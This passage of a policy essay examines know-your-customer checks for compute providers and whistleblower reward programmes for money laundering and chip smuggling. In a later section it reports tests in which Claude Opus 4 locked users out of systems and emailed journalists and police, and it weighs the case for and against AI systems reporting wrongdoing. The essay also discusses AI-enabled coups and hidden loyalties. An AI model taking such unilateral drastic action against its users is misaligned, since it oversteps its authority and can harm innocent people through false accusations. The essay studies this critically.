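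Requiring a reasonable belief in a specific danger would exclude many routine disputes, and a company with good records could rebut the presumption. But the parties would still have to argue both points in court, and a company might discourage staff from writing down safety concerns. Lawmakers could limit the 90-day presumption to reports made to an authority or through a formal internal channel. Employees who raise concerns in routine memos would still be protected, but they would first have to show that the memo contributed to their dismissal.

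## Do the two tools work together, and who escapes both?

Customer checks happen inside companies, so the employees who carry them out may be the only people who know whether they are done properly. Suppose two data centre operators each send a regulator 200 complete customer files. Staff at one looked up the owners, telephoned references and turned away four applicants, while staff at the other just copied each customer's answers onto the form. The two sets of files would look much the same. Egan and Heim asked in 2023 how a regulator would notice a compute provider that checked its customers badly or deliberately skipped the checks, especially since the provider would understand the technology far better than a new government office.

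Bank regulators have the same difficulty. Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026) gives as examples an analyst whose manager orders alerts closed without reviewing the payments, and a due diligence specialist who discovers that the owner named in a file is a stand-in for someone else. Suspicious activity reports rarely reveal such things because, as National Law Review's *FinCEN's April 1, 2026 NPRM (Notice of Proposed Rulemaking)* points out, they describe transactions, not a bank's decision to suppress a report. Stand-in owners have also become harder to catch from outside since FinCEN stopped collecting ownership reports from American companies.

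Regulators can find some sham checks without an insider by posing as suspicious customers, as researchers did with DNA providers and sellers of shell companies. Test orders work well against a supplier that is careless with everybody, but much less well against one that checks strangers properly and makes an exception for its most valuable client, because a tester can't pass for that client. Staff can see such exceptions, as some did at TD Bank.

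Customer-check rules help whistleblowers in turn. Many laws protect only people who report a violation. An engineer at a Texas data centre who suspects that a tenant is a front company may have no violation to report, because American providers have no general duty to identify their customers. If they had one, ignoring the warning signs would be a breach, and the engineer's report would be much easier to protect. Investigators could also compare the engineer's account with the customer file.

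### Rewards for reporting laundering and sanctions breaches

US law already offers rewards for reporting failed customer checks. An older reward scheme had produced almost no reports, according to FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026). Congress replaced it in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which offered up to 30% of the penalties collected in a successful case worth more than $1 million. But the Act set no minimum award, and Congress had to appropriate the money before anyone could receive it, so a bank employee could risk their career to help win a large case and legally receive nothing.

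A second law, passed in December 2022, fixed both problems. It guarantees awards of at least 10% and created a fund that collects penalties and pays awards without a new vote in Congress. Mayer Brown's *FinCEN's Proposed Whistleblower Program* (2026) puts the fund at $300 million. The 2022 law also extended the rewards to economic sanctions and several other national security rules, so an employee of a trading company that sells to a sanctioned buyer can qualify, as can a bank employee.

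FinCEN has accepted tips since May 2021 but has still not paid an award. According to FinCEN's *Whistleblower Program*, the agency will begin processing and paying awards only once it has a final regulation. It published a proposal in April 2026, and Legal 500 still described the final rule as pending at the end of November. The SEC moved much faster. Congress created its programme in 2010, the rules took effect in August 2011 and the first award followed a year later, according to American Banker's *Fincen's failure to write whistleblower rules damages its mission*. In September 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, announced ten awards totalling more than $150 million, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026).

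The number of tips is also small. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *The Need for Whistleblowers in Anti-Money Laundering Enforcement* quotes FinCEN's director, who said in May 2024 that the programme had received over 270 unique tips in its first three years. The SEC receives more than that in a typical week. FinCEN reports that original tips rose more than sixfold between the first and second years and nearly doubled in the third, but from a very low base. As far as FinCEN knows, about 20% of the early tips also went to other federal programmes, so many of the rest may have been new to the government. FinCEN has published too little about the resulting cases for anyone to tell how many tips were useful.

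Even a working whistleblower programme will pay awards in few cases. Mayer Brown counts two civil actions by FinCEN in 2025, for about $40 million, and 14 by the Treasury's sanctions office, for $265 million. If whistleblowers had prompted all 16 and the government had collected every dollar, awards of 10% to 30% would have come to between $30 million and $92 million. Justice Department cases would add to that. But awards are calculated without forfeited money, which is often a large part of a settlement. If a bank pays $100 million and $60 million of it is forfeiture, the whistleblower receives a share of the other $40 million.

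To claim an award under FinCEN's proposal, the best-informed people (compliance staff, internal auditors and directors) would also have to wait at least 120 days after learning of a problem before reporting it. The delay gives a company time to investigate and confess, and it discourages compliance officers from profiting by reporting problems they were hired to fix. But a launderer who moves $10 million a month could move about $40 million in that time. FinCEN could keep most of the delay's benefit and still let officers report at once if their managers have already rejected a written warning.

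### Paying for reports of chip smuggling

An employee who reports chip smuggling to FinCEN may help to start a case but receive no award, because FinCEN's whistleblower programme does not cover the Export Control Reform Act, the main legal basis for export controls. FinCEN shares tips with the Justice Department's export control section, and under the proposal it could also pass them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An export penalty would apparently count towards an award only if the same information also led to a successful case under a law the programme covers, for instance because the smugglers laundered their profits.

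The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would close this gap by creating a reward programme at BIS. Whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. Rounds's final text came to the floor on 20 May 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), and the Senate passed it without opposition.

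The House has been slower. The bill was pending there on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). In November, members of both parties pushed to pass three other China-related chip bills as part of the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), which reports this push, doesn't mention the whistleblower bill. That bill and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act will each lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session starts in January.

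*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the programme would probably pay for itself through new penalties, as the SEC's has. This is plausible when the violator is a large company with money in the United States. The penalty of about $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay would have supported an award of between $25 million and $76 million. Many smugglers, however, work through small front companies abroad. If BIS fined such a company $50 million and collected nothing, a whistleblower due 30% of the fine would also get nothing. The reward would therefore do most to encourage reports from employees of chip makers, server makers and large data centre companies, and least to expose the front companies that buy from them.

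BIS also needs people to read the tips, and its staff are already overloaded. If Congress passes the bill without funding more investigators, whistleblowers may take the risk of reporting and then hear nothing.

Egan and Heim suggested a similar reward for cloud providers' staff who reported violations of their proposed scheme, because the AI industry had nothing like the institutions that police money laundering. They paired the reward with substantial penalties for deliberate violations, partly because banks had long ignored their own reporting duty. The United States never adopted the scheme, but its November 2026 rule on remote access is an export control, so the chip bill's rewards would probably cover violations of it. A technician in Malaysia who knew that a tenant was secretly Chinese-owned might then have a financial reason to tell BIS.

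### How much do the tools add to each other?

Suppose customer checks catch 30% of violators and whistleblowers also expose 30%. If the chance of escaping one tool doesn't depend on whether a violator escapes the other, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of violators escape both, and the two tools together catch 51%. The total is only 30% if both tools catch the same people, and 60% if they never do. If whistleblowers would have exposed half of those the checks catch, the overlap is 15% and the total is 30 + 30 − 15 = 45%.

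For a bad customer of an honest supplier, the figure is probably closer to 30%. A well-prepared front company tends to get past both tools, because the supplier's staff see the same forged papers as its compliance department, and a small front may employ only people who are part of the scheme. For a buyer with many ordinary employees, 51% is a better guess, because a data centre's technicians can see who uses the machines without relying on the ownership papers.

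Neither figure applies to a complicit supplier, because its own checks catch almost nobody. If the checks catch 2% of such suppliers and whistleblowers expose 30%, the total is only about 31%. Even that may be too high, because the executives who override the checks may also control the internal hotline and decide whom to dismiss, which lets them disable both tools. An external channel removes some of that control, which is a good reason to reward people for using one.

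When a developer is the danger, how well the two tools work together depends on what the developer is hiding. A compute provider can measure an undeclared training run and an employee can report it. Their reasons for missing it would be largely unrelated, so a combined catch rate of 51% is plausible. If the developer is instead hiding a failed safety test, the provider sees nothing unusual and detection depends almost entirely on staff. Nobody has measured either tool's catch rate for AI, so these comparisons show only the direction of the differences, not the actual rates.

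The total also falls if some violators are out of reach of both tools. Suppose 40% are, and each tool independently catches half of the rest. Each still catches 30% of all violators, but together they catch 45%, and no improvement to either could raise the total above 60%.

### Violators beyond the reach of both

A developer that trains on its own chips has no compute provider to check it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify a government before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would verify the notice before granting access. A company with its own data centre would verify its own notice. The board also mentions tamper-detecting power meters, which could help show that a large training run was under way by reporting a data centre's energy use without revealing what the chips were computing. A large developer escapes customer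 checks more easily than whistleblowing, because it employs many people who could report it.

People who download open-weight models can escape both tools. A server with eight H100 chips has a total processing performance of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the level at which the BIS remote access rule applies. It can run many of these models, and its owner can use them without an account with the developer or colleagues who might report misuse. The developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers a danger. Publishing a model also lets researchers study it without asking permission, so the loss of customer checks doesn't by itself settle whether to publish. But that loss makes the remaining checks more important, such as those on DNA orders, because someone who gets dangerous biological advice from a downloaded model may still have to order DNA.

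A government can exempt its own programmes from customer checks and make it a crime to disclose those programmes. The official channels open to Americans with security clearances help only if the people who receive the reports are independent of whoever approved the programme. People in authoritarian states usually have no such channel unless they defect, as Pasechnik did.

Developers can also avoid strict countries by renting data centres in laxer ones, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. Some staff there can qualify for rewards, because FinCEN's proposal doesn't require a whistleblower to be American. But American law gives them little protection from a foreign employer, and a firm with no American assets may never pay the penalty they would get a share of. Egan and Heim wanted an international body for compute, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, to align standards and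 share information about risks. It would reduce the number of lax countries, though some governments would probably adopt its rules without enforcing them, as some do with the task force's rules.

Whistleblower channels everywhere are less likely to expose small, loyal teams. If *n* people know about a violation and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is lower when the team is small (low *n*) and loyal (low *p*).

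| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 87% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

In practice, people don't decide independently. If managers dismiss the first person who complains, the other 99 may keep quiet, so 87% is probably too high. But the comparison explains why a leader with something to hide would tell very few people and choose them for loyalty. Three co-founders with large shareholdings may keep the secret without any threats or silencing agreements.

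### Automation and the missing witnesses

Automation could move a case from the first row of the table to the second. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse to help or warn somebody. If AI systems could do that work, a small group could manage without them. Similarly, an AI company that automated its safety testing would need fewer people to do it, so fewer could report a suppressed result.

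One objection is that the remaining employees would each know more. In a company of 100 specialists, each may see only a fragment of the project and not recognise the violation. If ten supervisors see the whole project, each might have a 10% chance of reporting the violation. The chance of at least one report would then be 65%, which is still lower than 87% but much higher than 18%.

Automated work can also leave unusually good evidence. A manager may tell a human tester in person to bury a result, leaving no record, whereas instructions to an AI system normally pass through a computer that can record them. These records help only if someone outside the leadership can read them and the leaders can't delete them. Laws on AI companies could require both, and such a rule would be easier to write before automation has replaced most of the staff.

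Both objections are weak if automation leaves only a few loyal people in charge. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and to let auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties to particular people. A refusal could make up for some of the lost human resistance, but no one outside the company would learn from it what the leaders had attempted.

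### Should AI systems report wrongdoing?

In tests, some models have already tried to report wrongdoing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model, describes simulated workplaces in which the model found evidence of serious misconduct by its users. When it had command-line access and instructions such as to "act boldly", it often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that the rate of whistleblowing varied widely between models. Instructions to act morally raised the rate substantially, while a detailed workflow and more tools lowered it.

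The case for allowing AI systems to report wrongdoing is that a system may see every document in a company and has no salary or visa to lose. Executives who knew it might report them would find it harder to get rid of witnesses by automating their jobs. The argument is serious because fear of retaliation silences many people who have good evidence.

The main objection to letting AI systems report crimes is that they would make mistakes. Suppose AI systems handle 10 million business tasks a day, of which 100 involve a serious crime. A model that reported all 100, and wrongly reported one in 10,000 of the others, would accuse about 1,000 innocent users every day. A person who found a suspicious spreadsheet could ask a colleague about it or wait a week before reporting it, but an AI system may see only the files it is given, and a rival could plant forged ones. AI systems are also sensitive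 to the wording of their instructions, which is worrying because a whistleblower's decision should depend mostly on the evidence.

Copies of a model are also poor substitutes for independent witnesses. Employees have different backgrounds and friends, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake or be fooled by the same trick, so a hundred copies may count as little more than one potential reporter in the table's terms. Company leaders who control the training may also be able to remove the model's tendency to report.

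In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that an AI system could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. But it wants Claude to rule out unauthorised reports for now, because it doesn't think the model's judgement is good enough and because society has not prepared for such reports. Claude can still raise concerns or decline to continue. This is reasonable while error rates are unknown, but it leaves a gap when the person instructing Claude is the wrongdoer.

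A company could narrow the gap by naming in advance a person, such as a compliance officer, whom its AI systems may report concerns to. That person would check the facts before accusing anyone. This would work well against a dishonest salesperson but badly against a dishonest chief executive. For the most dangerous uses, a law could require the company to preserve these reports for a regulator, so that nobody inside the company could quietly erase them.

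### Leaders whom no identity check would flag

*Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that leaders with strong narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits have caused some of history's worst atrocities, and that advanced technology could give a future leader of this kind far more lasting power. Customer checks offer almost no protection against such people, because they verify facts such as a founder's ownership stake and sanctions status but don't assess personality.

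Colleagues may see conduct that a passport check misses, such as lies to the board or the punishment of anyone who disagrees. But whistleblower laws protect reports of violations and dangers, not assessments of personality. An employee who reports that the chief executive is a psychopath may have no legal protection and may be sued for defamation. The employee is much safer reporting that the chief executive ordered a tester to delete a result. A board could see a pattern in several such reports over the years that it couldn't see in a single report, provided that somebody keeps them together and the chief executive doesn't control the file.

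Charm and skill at deception can help a leader win over an investigator as well as an employer, so Althaus and Baumann want research into measures of these traits that people can't easily fake. Reliable tests could help boards and voters, but a government could also use them to label its opponents malevolent, and an inaccurate test could end an innocent person's career. Until much better measures exist, specific conduct is a fairer basis for action than a diagnosis.

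### Misuse by rivals and governments

A company could also use these channels to hurt a competitor. Egan and Heim would let the government order a compute provider to pause a customer's service, and a false tip could trigger such an order. At $2 per chip-hour, a developer renting 4,000 chips would lose about $1.9 million of computing time over a ten-day suspension. Officials should therefore look for independent evidence before acting, except in an emergency, and the developer should get a quick appeal.

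Rewards need similar limits. FinCEN's proposal would let it permanently bar people who repeatedly submit false information, and the programme offers no amnesty to whistleblowers who took part in the crime, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's New Whistleblower Program*. The bar deters malicious tips, and the lack of amnesty stops criminals from gaining immunity by reporting, although it may also discourage reports from junior employees who signed sham customer checks under orders. Prosecutors could reduce that risk by publishing how much leniency such employees can expect.

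Large providers may try to shape the rules in their own favor. Egan and Heim welcomed Microsoft's support for customer checks but warned that a government relying on industry expertise also needed outside experts to avoid regulatory capture. Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A big cloud company can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of customers, so it may not mind rules expensive enough to drive out smaller competitors.

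Governments can misuse the information too. Customer files reveal who is building what, and officials could use them to favour an ally's company or harass a critic's. Whistleblower reports can expose the person who sent them. FinCEN must protect identifying information, but Mayer Brown notes that the proposed rule would let it share tips with foreign law enforcement authorities. That could endanger an employee who reports a state-linked company from inside the country that controls it. Laws can limit both risks by restricting the use of files and tips to listed offences, requiring a record of every official who opens them and letting an independent inspector review the records. FinCEN should also have to obtain a foreign whistleblower's consent, or remove anything that could identify them, before sharing their tip abroad.
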